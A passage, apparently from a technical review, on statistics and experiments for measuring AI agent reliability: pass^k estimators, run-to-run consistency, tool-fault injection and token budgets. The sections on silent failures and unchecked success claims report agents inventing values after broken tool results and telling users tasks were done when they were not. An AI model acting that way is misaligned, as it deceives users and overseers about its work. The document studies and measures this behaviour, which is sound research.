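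The unbiased estimator is correct on average, although its zero looks too harsh here. If the agent has an 80% chance of success on each run, its chance of succeeding in all five is 0.33, which is what the simpler formula gives after four successes. But the tester doesn't know the agent's true chance, and the same agent would get different counts in other tests. It would succeed in all five runs about 33% of the time, when the simpler formula gives 1, and in four runs about 41% of the time, when the formula gives 0.33. Averaged over all possible counts, the simpler formula gives 0.48, well above the true value. The unbiased estimator gives 1 in about a third of tests and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.33.

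| True chance of success per run | True pass^5 | Average of the unbiased estimator, 5 runs | Average of $(c/5)^5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 11.0% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 32.8% | 47.8% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, attribute the upward bias to sampling with replacement. The simpler formula gives the chance of drawing $k$ successes from the recorded runs when each run goes back into the pool after it is drawn, so one lucky run can be counted as several successes.

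With five runs and $k=5$, the unbiased estimator can only give 0 or 1 for each task, so its value for a single task is very imprecise. For an agent with an 80% chance of success on each run, its standard deviation is 0.47, which falls to 0.19 with 20 runs. Averaging over many tasks also reduces the error. Neither formula justifies certainty about a task that the agent passed every time, since an agent with an 87% chance of success on each run passes all five runs about half the time.

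A worse mistake is to raise the average success rate of the whole benchmark, $m$, to the power $k$, which gives too low a number unless all the tasks are equally hard. For $k=2$ the size of the error is easy to see. If $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the success probabilities across tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^2 = \mathbb{E}[p^2] = m^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

Squaring the average leaves out the second term. That term is large on real benchmarks, because an agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, and the error grows with $k$. The same shortcut overstates pass@k, because it assumes that another attempt helps equally on every task. The table shows the shortcut's results for two agents from Bjarnason and colleagues' study.

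| | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral-2 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| pass^5, measured task by task | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| pass^5, from the benchmark average | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| pass@5, measured task by task | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| pass@5, from the benchmark average | 87.9% | 99.4% |

For DeepSWE-preview, the shortcut understates pass^5 by a factor of about 30. It would make the agent look almost incapable of repeating a success, although the agent solves many tasks every time.

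### The Princeton study and its correction

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They ran 14 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The second was the airline part of τ-bench. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. They set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, which don't let users change it. In other parts of the study, they introduced tool faults and reworded the instructions.

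The study measures three kinds of consistency between runs. Outcome consistency measures whether the agent gets the same pass or fail result each time. Trajectory consistency compares how often each type of action occurs and the order of the actions. The order score is calculated by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. If one run searches, reads and edits while another reads, searches and edits, they match perfectly on frequency but score only 0.33 on order. Resource consistency measures how much the cost, time and number of calls vary.

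The order of an agent's steps can matter even when both runs succeed. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that sometimes charges a customer's card before it checks the stock and sometimes afterwards. If something interrupts the run between those steps, an agent that charges first leaves the customer having paid for an item that may be out of stock. In other tasks the order makes no difference, so a low score on this measure isn't necessarily a fault.

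The figures for outcome consistency in the preprint are wrong. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's page, explains the mistake and gives corrected results for 15 agents. With $K$ runs of a task and an observed success rate $\hat p$, the original formula was

$$1-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p).$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the usual sample variance, which divides by $K-1$. Whenever the runs disagree, the fraction equals $K/(K-1)$, whatever the success rate. For five runs the formula gives $1-1.25=-0.25$, which the researchers' code turned into 0, so one failure in five counted the same as an almost even split. The published measure was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Four readers independently noticed the mistake.

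The new formula is

$$C=(2\hat p-1)^2.$$

A task scores 1 when all its runs agree and 0 when exactly half succeed. With five runs, it scores 0.36 if one run differs from the rest and 0.04 if the split is three to two.

This fixes the problem, but the new score still needs careful interpretation. An agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1. That is correct for a measure of consistency, since users at least know what to expect, but it means that a high score alone doesn't show that an agent works well. The score also depends on accuracy, because an agent's results can vary much more when its accuracy is near 50% than when it is close to 0% or 100%. The corrected results show this pattern.

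| Accuracy | Number of agents | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 74–80% | 4 | 0.81–0.87 |
| 44–72% | 8 | 0.55–0.73 |
| 27–28% | 2 | 0.69–0.70 |
| 16.7% | 1 | 0.80 |

The least accurate agent is thus more consistent on this measure than all but four of the others. Even an agent that failed at random, with the same 16.7% chance of success on every task, would average about 0.56 over five runs.

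Part of that 0.56 comes from the small number of runs. For an agent with true success probability $p$, the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}[C]=(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}.$$

A fair coin should score 0, but with five tosses it scores 0.2 on average, because five tosses can't split exactly in half and often split less evenly than 3–2. Scores below 1 are therefore somewhat too high. Computing $(KC-1)/(K-1)$ removes this bias and would lower the range of 0.55–0.87 on the project's page to about 0.44–0.84, assuming that the new results still use five runs per task.

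It is more useful for a user to know how often an agent can repeat a success. The listed figures allow a rough estimate if they weight both benchmarks equally. After solving a task once, the least accurate agent would solve it again about 63% of the time, while the most accurate agent, with 80% accuracy, would do so about 94% of the time. Their outcome-consistency scores are much closer, at 0.80 and 0.85, because the least accurate agent gets most of its score from repeated failures.

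The corrected page gives trajectory scores of 0.77–0.90 for the types of action and 0.58–0.78 for their order. Princeton University describes the agents as consistent in what they do but not in when they do it. Resource scores range from 0.68 to 0.81, which means an agent's use of money, time and calls on the same task typically varied by about 20–40% of its average. A company that budgets for the average would often overspend on an individual job.

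### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

The study's best-known claim is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. On the corrected page, the finding covers 24 months of model releases. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were clearly more accurate than earlier ones but only slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

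The overall reliability score averages three parts: consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. It ranges from 0.69 for the least accurate agent to 0.87 for one with 74.6% accuracy. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80%, but the two measures are hard to compare. Most agents already score above 0.9 for robustness, so that part has little room to rise. Outcome consistency tends to fall as an agent's accuracy rises from near zero to about 50%, and rises only after that. Some of reliability's lag behind accuracy therefore comes from how the researchers built the score. The UK AI Security Institute has reported a contrary finding on reliability. The researchers also blocked access to leaked answers and repaired broken tools in their GAIA setup, so differences between the preprint's figures and the new ones don't come from the models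 alone.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k shows, without relying on the combined score, that agents often fail at tasks they can solve. Bjarnason and colleagues found the same gap with different models and tasks.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a stronger model was much more consistent than a weaker one. The agents diagnose outages in large software systems. Each agent receives measurements, logs and records of calls between services, and must name the component that caused the fault. The researchers ran 90 cases three times with two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model worked with two scaffolds, a simple one that lets it query the data in SQL, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

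| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, SQL scaffold | 68.5% | 84.1% |
| Average accuracy, Codex | 68.9% | 87.0% |
| Cases solved in at least one of three runs | 84–86% | 2–7 points higher |
| Cases solved in some runs but not all | 32–36% | 7–8% |
| Accuracy in each of the three runs, Codex | 62%, 69%, 76% | 87–88% |

Average accuracy rose by 16 to 18 points, but pass@3, the share of cases solved at least once, rose by only 2 to 7. Most of the improvement came from cases that Luna solved in some runs and Sol solved in every run. Pass^3, the share solved in all three runs, rose from about half to roughly four-fifths. Bi and colleagues conclude that a stronger model mainly improves reliability.

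Luna already solved 84–86% of the cases at least once, so there was less room for improvement in the other direction. But higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the fall in mixed results. An agent with 87% accuracy over three runs could have mixed results on up to 39% of the cases if it never failed the same case twice. Sol's failures were instead concentrated on a few cases that it failed every time, and people could take over those cases. The comparison covers only two models and one kind of work.

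Further training can have a similar effect. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open-weight model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after training that rewarded successful runs. On 507 business tasks in five areas, the average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the area. The gain in pass@5 was not statistically significant and pass@20 barely changed, but the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose. The training mostly made the agent better at repeating what it could already do. In banking support, the observed success rate rose on 69 of 104 tasks but fell on 28.

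The Princeton researchers, by contrast, report that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones from the same developer, or more so. They suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more. Differences in the models' success rates could also explain the result. Consistency falls when a model goes from almost never solving a task to solving it half the time, but rises when it goes from solving it two-thirds of the time to nearly always. Both can happen to the same model on different tasks, so there may be no general answer to whether stronger models vary less.

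### How many runs, and on how many tasks

The number of runs a tester needs depends on whether the conclusion is about these particular tasks or about tasks of this kind. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of error. Suppose a tester picks $M$ tasks at random from a large population and runs each $n$ times. The average score then has a variance of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{M}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{Mn}.$$

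The first term comes from chance in which tasks are in the test, and the second from chance in each run. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, whereas adding tasks shrinks both.

They illustrate this with 20 simulated tasks, whose success probabilities they drew evenly from between 0 and 1, and 20 runs of each. The average success rate was 48%. A tester who treated the 400 runs as 400 independent pieces of evidence would report a standard error (the typical error of the average) of 2.5 points. The correct figure is 7.3 points, nearly three times as high. For tasks of this kind, the formula gives the following standard errors on average:

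| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 1 run each | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 tasks, 20 runs each | 400 | 6.5–7 points |
| 20 tasks, unlimited runs each | Unlimited | 6.5 points |
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | 400 | 2.5 points |

The best way to measure an agent's average performance on some kind of work is therefore to spend the budget on new tasks and run each one once. Running each task once doesn't measure consistency, though, and measuring pass^k takes at least $k$ runs per task. Milletarì and Kundu do not settle how best to divide a fixed budget between tasks and runs.

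Comparing two agents on the same benchmark is different again. Both face the same tasks, so only the variation between runs matters if the tester just wants to know which agent does better on that benchmark. If the scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the true difference is $\delta$, the usual calculation asks for about

$$n=\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of the whole benchmark per agent. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median $\sigma$ of 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference then takes 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Nine runs of 500 tasks already mean 4,500 attempts for each agent. A benchmark with 100 tasks of the same kind would need about 45 runs, because its scores vary more.

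A company that wants to automate one particular task needs 59 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time. This is because an agent with a 95% success rate would pass all 59 runs with probability $0.95^{59}$, which is just under 0.05. Showing a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 runs without a failure.

| Question | What it takes |
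|---|---|
| Is one agent 10 points better than another on a 500-task benchmark? | One run each may be enough |
| Is it 2 points better? | About 9 runs each |
| Is it 1 point better? | About 36 runs each |
| What is the agent's pass^5? | At least 5 runs of each task, and preferably more |
| Does it succeed at least 95% of the time on one task? | 59 runs without a failure |
| Does it succeed at least 99% of the time? | 299 runs without a failure |
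| How well does it do on other tasks of this kind? | More tasks |

All of these figures assume that the runs are independent. If a slow server makes several runs fail together, those runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

Repeated runs also measure variation only within one test setting. An agent that passes the same refund task 299 times has dealt with the same request, policy and database each time, and it may still fail when a customer phrases the request differently or the database returns an error. Repeated runs also don't reveal mistakes in the test itself. If the answer key is wrong, a competent agent fails every time, and its failures look consistent. When Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 airline tasks in τ-bench with the 26 verified ones, agents were much more accurate on the verified tasks, but they weren't reliably more consistent.

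## Experiments that change what the agent observes

To find out what an agent does with its feedback, testers change the feedback and compare the scores. Repeating a run under identical conditions shows only how much the agent's results vary.

The simplest experiment is to run each task twice, once normally and once with the tool results hidden, for example by replacing each result with a neutral line saying the command has run. If the score stays the same, the task doesn't measure the use of feedback, however many tools the agent calls. The agent may know the answer from training, the instruction may contain everything it needs, or the grader may accept a guess.

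Delaying the results is a milder test. Normally the agent chooses action $a_t$ after reading observation $o_t$. With a delay of one step, it has to choose from

$$(o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

without knowing what its last action did. An agent that is only collecting facts should lose little, because the facts still arrive. An agent repairing a program should lose more, since it must choose its next edit before it sees whether the last one worked.

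If the score falls when results are blanked out, the missing information may not be the only cause. Blank results are unusual, and an agent can use up its budget by repeating a call that returns nothing. Asking the model to write out all its actions in advance avoids this problem.

Two experiments described earlier made similar comparisons. In the ReAct study, searching Wikipedia helped with fact-checking but not with question answering, so that model could evidently do at least as well on the question-answering test from memory as with feedback. In program repair, SWE-agent solved nearly ten times as many tasks as the same model writing each patch in one go, although feedback wasn't the only difference.

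### Faults that announce themselves

A tester can also damage some of the feedback rather than remove it. Rabanser and colleagues made API calls, logins and tools fail, changed the format of data and tool interfaces, and reworded the instructions. They divided the agent's accuracy under each change by its ordinary accuracy and capped the result at 1, so a score of 0.9 means the agent kept 90% of its ordinary accuracy.

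In the fault condition, each call had a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures made up 90% of the faults, and incomplete, malformed or empty responses made up the rest. In the format condition, a field called "flight_number" might become "flightNumber", and the date 2024-01-15 might become January 15, 2024. GPT-4o reworded each instruction in five ways, imitating a hurried user with typos and abbreviations. Princeton University's corrected page gives the results for 15 agents.

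| Change | Lowest score | Median | Highest | Agents that kept at least 95% of their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Changed formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 9 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 2 |

The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but have trouble with wording. One reason may be that retries hid most of the faults from the agents. In the published pseudocode, the software around the tools retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees anything, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.105$, which reduces the share of calls on which the agent sees a fault from 20% to about 2%. An agent that makes ten calls would see at least one fault in about 19% of its runs. Even if every fault made its run fail,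 the agent would keep about 81% of its accuracy.

The rewording, by contrast, affected every task, and it could change a task's difficulty as well as its style. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital. A version that dropped a detail would make the task harder, and any resulting failure would be counted against the agent. However, all the agents received the same versions, so the differences between them still provide some evidence of how well they cope with informal instructions.

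### Faults that look like success

An error message tells the agent that something went wrong and often what it was, but many faults produce no error message. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, a 2026 audit of scientific tools, defines a silent failure as one in which the call appears to succeed, the result is inadequate for the task, and nothing makes this clear to the agent or the user. For example, if a database returns only the first 100 matching records without indicating that there are more, the agent may report that there are no others.

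In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared announced and silent faults on the same tasks. They built 400 tasks, such as finding a share price and converting it to euros, from 270 simulated tools, and put the fault on a tool the agent needed. A one-off fault affected only the first call, so calling the tool again gave the right result. After a lasting fault, the agent had to find another tool or, if there was none, stop. Some runs used a prompt that warned that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover.

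| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | – | 71% | – |
| Announced, one-off | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Announced, lasting | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Silent, one-off | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Silent, lasting | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

With the warning, Claude handled announced one-off faults almost as well as tasks without faults, so it could recover but often didn't unless warned. Across the nine models tested, warned agents recovered from 81% of announced one-off faults but only about 28% of silent ones. A second call would have returned the correct value, but an agent can't tell that it needs one when the first result looks ordinary. Calling every tool twice would be inefficient, and it wouldn't reveal a lasting fault that gives the same wrong answer each time.

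Larger models were only slightly better at recovering. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with a success rate 17.9 points higher on tasks without faults, but a recovery rate only 4.9 points higher. Six models from several developers are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences. These success rates also can't be compared with Princeton's, because Zhu and colleagues added a fault to every task.

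An agent that fails after a silent fault may have missed the fault, or noticed it but been unable to work around it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured noticing and recovery separately. Six models worked on 24 tasks involving file systems, travel bookings and other simulated services, with at most one fault per run. The fault was a timeout, a tool that disappeared, a renamed parameter or a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20–60%. A language model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

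Agents did so in 91.3% of runs with an announced fault and in 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs in which the call had worked, so the wrong values raised the rate by only 32 points. The rates were almost identical across the three announced faults, although each fault required a different response. The judge agreed with Kraishan's coding in 86% of the runs that both coded.

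Some of the missed values were probably impossible to spot. If a service returns a price of 130 instead of 100, even a careful agent can't detect the error without something to compare the price with. But an agent can catch a fuel level above the tank's capacity, or a list that has lost an item since the agent last read it.

Kraishan also compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, with non-reasoning versions from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but there was no clear difference in recovery. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, especially since the results were clearest in only one pair, but the results are evidence against assuming that a model that reasons longer will also check its tools more carefully.

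This study counted an agent as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a run without faults. Two fault-free runs by the same model matched only 63.3% of the time, and runs with a wrong value matched 60.4% of the time. Only the loss of a tool clearly reduced the match, to 39.9%. The measure can understate the harm of silent faults because it ignores what the agent tells the user. For example, an agent that reports the wrong fuel level can still leave the environment in the correct state.

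Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what agents tell the user when a tool fails. Their main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. Each question asked for a fictional value, such as an account balance, that the model could get only from a tool. The tool never returned a usable value, however often the model called it, so the correct reply was to say that the lookup had failed. The researchers counted a reply as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value without a warning or gave a false reason for not providing a value.

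| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error message or timeout | 0% |
| "Success", with the value cut off | 3.5% |
| "Success", with no data | 8.1% |
| "Success", with the needed field missing | 14.0% |
| "Success", with out-of-date or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| "Success", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "Success", with the value redacted | 45.3% |

Many of these faults were visible in the result, so undetectable errors can't explain the whole pattern. The model reported failures accurately when the tool announced them, but often gave a value anyway when it had to recognise the failure itself. Passing on a garbled value as the balance also counted as dishonest, so not every dishonest reply contained an invented number. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents recovered correctly from 19–68% of tool faults and ended 6–26% of runs with faults by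 confidently stating invented information. The agents began inventing information when they first received bad data and accepted it, before any retry.

Telling agents to check their results helped in one study but not in another. Kraishan told two models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, and they noticed wrong values no more often than without the instruction (59.6% compared with 60.6%). Sethi and colleagues added a sentence requiring the model to state whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED before it answered, and dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The findings probably differ because the fault was usually visible in the result Sethi's model received, so the model only had to acknowledge it, while Kraishan's agents often needed something to compare the result with.

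*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes software that checks whether the results of related queries agree. For example, the number of orders over €100 plus the number of all other orders must equal the total. If the API ignores the €100 filter, the sum will be wrong. Agents that received a warning still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time, because they tended to supply a number anyway. When the prompt also allowed them to answer that the value could not be determined, the rate fell to 18.2%. Allowing that answer without giving the warning had no effect.

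This protection works by getting the agent to decline some tasks. At a 25% fault rate, protected agents answered 67% of tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with 24.6% for unprotected agents. Someone still has to do the remaining third of the tasks.

### Claims of success that the agent did not check

An agent can also mislead its user when the tools work correctly, for example by telling a customer that it has issued a refund without ever checking the account. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted such claims in 9,876 recorded runs by agents from eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

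| Domain | Failed runs | Failures in which the agent claimed success | Such claims as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | Less than 1% |

If every successful airline and retail run ended with a claim of success, about one claim in nine was false. A company that relied on closing messages would miss nearly half of the agents' failures.

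Advani identified the claims by searching the closing messages of failed runs for phrases such as "all set". People agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. The label depends only on the closing message and the failed grade, so it may also cover runs in which the agent did what it said but should have done something else.

Unlike in the airline and retail domains, the simulated customer in telecom can check whether the problem is solved. This may prevent false claims, since a customer whose phone still doesn't work will say so. But Advani compared existing runs, and telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways. An experiment could isolate the effect of the customer's check by running the same telecom tasks with and without it.

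False claims were even more common in AppWorld, a test in which agents handle email, payments and shopping through apps. Advani looked at failed runs in which the agent had recorded either success or failure in a database, and found that 75.8% were recorded as successes. The agents in these runs had often read the apps' data without changing anything, then declared the job finished. The figure comes from older models and only two scaffolds, and it leaves out runs that stopped without recording a status, but it doesn't depend on interpreting the agent's wording.

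Having a second language model read the transcript is not an adequate safeguard. Advani tried five models as judges of the τ²-bench runs, with several prompts. The best reached 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means perfectly separating false claims from true ones. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the agent had done the work. Checking the database itself is better, as Anthropic advises for graders.

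### Errors in the agent's own history

Everything an agent writes becomes part of what it reads later, including its mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether this makes further mistakes more likely. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs.

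Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The growing length of the text could have caused this by itself, so the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, any fall in accuracy since the first turn had to come from the length of the text. Histories with more errors were the same length, so any further fall had to come from the errors.

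Accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so wrong totals carried forward can't explain the decline. Very large models without reasoning, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but got worse as the errors increased. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way continues a history full of errors with more errors.

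The formulas for long tasks given earlier assumed a constant error rate. Suppose instead that the chance of a mistake is $\varepsilon_0 + ke$, where $e$ is the share of earlier steps that were wrong and $k$ is the strength of the effect. If $k$ is less than 1, the share of errors eventually settles at

$$e = \frac{\varepsilon_0}{1-k}.$$

With $\varepsilon_0 = 1\%$, a strength of 0.5 doubles the long-run error rate to 2%, and a strength of 0.9 raises it to 10%. These strengths are illustrative, but they show how an agent with a low initial error rate could become much less accurate during a long run. Self-conditioning could also be one cause of the rise in failure rate within a task that Zhao's analysis of METR's data suggested.

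Reasoning removed the effect in the models tested. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers. This may be because training that rewards correct results made them less likely to continue a pattern, or because the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

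Asking models to check their earlier work helped less than removing old turns from the context. Checking helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Removing old turns is easy in this task because the model needs only the latest total, but an agent repairing a program may need something it read fifty steps ago.

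Most agents do work very different from adding numbers, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic tests. They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes and got stuck, and estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a household test resembled self-conditioning. An agent can also repeat a mistake because it never knew how to do the task, so these percentages don't show how many failures self-conditioning caused.

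A later experiment found a similar effect in harder problems, but reasoning didn't remove it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts into the context of 11 models working on eight kinds of reasoning task. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new attempts contained errors structured like the old ones. Neither outside feedback nor a successful check by the model itself eliminated the effect. These models saw failed attempts at a problem, whereas Sinha's saw a long series of their own routine answers. The result suggests that the stable accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning models may not carry over to tasks where an earlier attempt provides a tempting but wrong approach. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a related problem, in which agents built on small models repeat a call they have just seen fail.

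Earlier errors may affect an agent differently if it has corrected them. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined runs in which an agent recovered from one error and later made another. The agent recovered from the second error in 76.0% of cases if it was the same type as the first, and in 47.5% if it was a different type. The earlier correction may give the agent an example to follow. Alternatively, some types of error may be easier to fix than others, and a type the agent has already fixed is more likely to be an easy one. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the first error in the history of every run and removing its correction from half of them.

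### From the effect of a fault to its cost in use

Testers can attribute a difference in scores to a single change if they keep everything else the same and run enough trials. They still don't know how often the fault occurs in real use, because they chose the fault rate. Sethi and colleagues' overall rate of 14.1% dishonest replies is an average over eight types of failure, only two of which the tool announced. If half the failures had been announced, the same model's rate would have been 9.4%.

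A company needs to know both how much damage a fault does and how often it occurs. Suppose a share $f$ of tasks meets a silent one-off fault like those in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the warning, would then be

$$77\% \times (1-f) + 5.75\% \times f.$$

If silent faults affect one task in a hundred, success falls by 0.7 points. If announced one-off faults affect one task in ten, success falls by 2.8 points, even though the agent handles each of them much better than a silent fault. Announced faults could therefore cause more failures overall, while silent faults cause more of the failures that nobody notices.

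The company can count announced faults in its error logs. Silent faults don't appear there, so it has to look for them by comparing related queries or checking a sample of results against another source.

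## Experiments that change how long and how often an agent may try

When a run reaches its token or time limit, the harness stops it and the grader usually records a failure. The agent may have been close to the answer or repeating itself. Testers can find out which by raising the limit and checking whether the score rises. They can also let the agent submit more than one answer, or give the same model a different scaffold.

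Published benchmark scores are hard to compare because many sources don't report the limits on tokens or submissions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 published sources of benchmark results. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 28 didn't state how many submissions each run allowed. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, then varied both limits in their own experiment.

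### The UK institute's experiment

The main experiment used three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold, based on ReAct. For two hacking benchmarks, the researchers reused the institute's earlier data on ten models for one and five for the other, which brings the total to twelve models.

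| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | Usual limit, in tokens | Limit in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line jobs | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge questions | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million |
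| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Short hacking exercises | 71 | 2.5–50 million | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | A simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps | 1 | 10–100 million | 100 million |

The new limits allow fewer calls than their size suggests, because they count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. An agent that reads an average of 65,000 tokens per call uses up 10 million in about 150 calls.

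Long runs also need compaction. Whenever the context grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with the model's summary of them. Every run used this method, so the experiment can't show how much compaction helps or what the agent loses when the summary omits details.

An agent could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs it received oracle feedback, and the run ended at the first correct submission. On HealthBench, which awards partial credit, this feedback told the agent how many points it had scored. In the other half it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In both conditions it then received a standard prompt to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. If three submissions in a row were effectively the same answer, a second language model ended the run. Each model had five runs per task in each condition, but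 the hacking data came only from runs with oracle feedback.

### What a larger budget adds

One set of long runs is enough to estimate the score at every smaller budget. If run $i$ earns its best score $s_i$ after $\kappa_i$ tokens, its score at budget $t$ is

$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } \kappa_i \le t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the budget curve is the average of $S_i(t)$ over all runs. This assumes that an agent with less to spend would have worked in the same way up to the cut-off, which is reasonable if the agent doesn't know its limit.

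Compared with the usual budget, the full budget added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 11.7 on FrontierMath, averaged over the six models. It added only 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on each of SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. The two large gains varied between models, with standard deviations of 10 to 11 points. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so its average gain amounts to about one and a half tasks.

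McFadyen and colleagues measured the small gains on the two software benchmarks against the highest of the usual limits. TerminalBench sets a time limit for each task, with a median of 15 minutes and a maximum of 3.3 hours, and their baseline was the number of tokens that 3.3 hours would allow. Their baseline on SWE-Bench Pro was 250 turns, although some published tests allow only 50. Stricter limits may therefore lower scores by much more than 1.3 or 0.3 points.

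The researchers also checked whether each model's score was still rising at the end of its curve, which they defined as growing by at least 1 point for every tenfold increase in tokens. All six models met this threshold on TerminalBench, and all ten met it on the short hacking exercises. The threshold is low, since a model can meet it by gaining only 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

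On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than the newer ones. A comparison at a low limit can therefore understate the progress between them, because it misses more of the newer models' ability.

Few runs without feedback used up their tokens. On every benchmark except TerminalBench, where 34.5% ran out of tokens, at least 92% ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer. A flat curve may therefore mean only that this scaffold gave the agent no way to get past its first few ideas.

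### Budgets that made little difference

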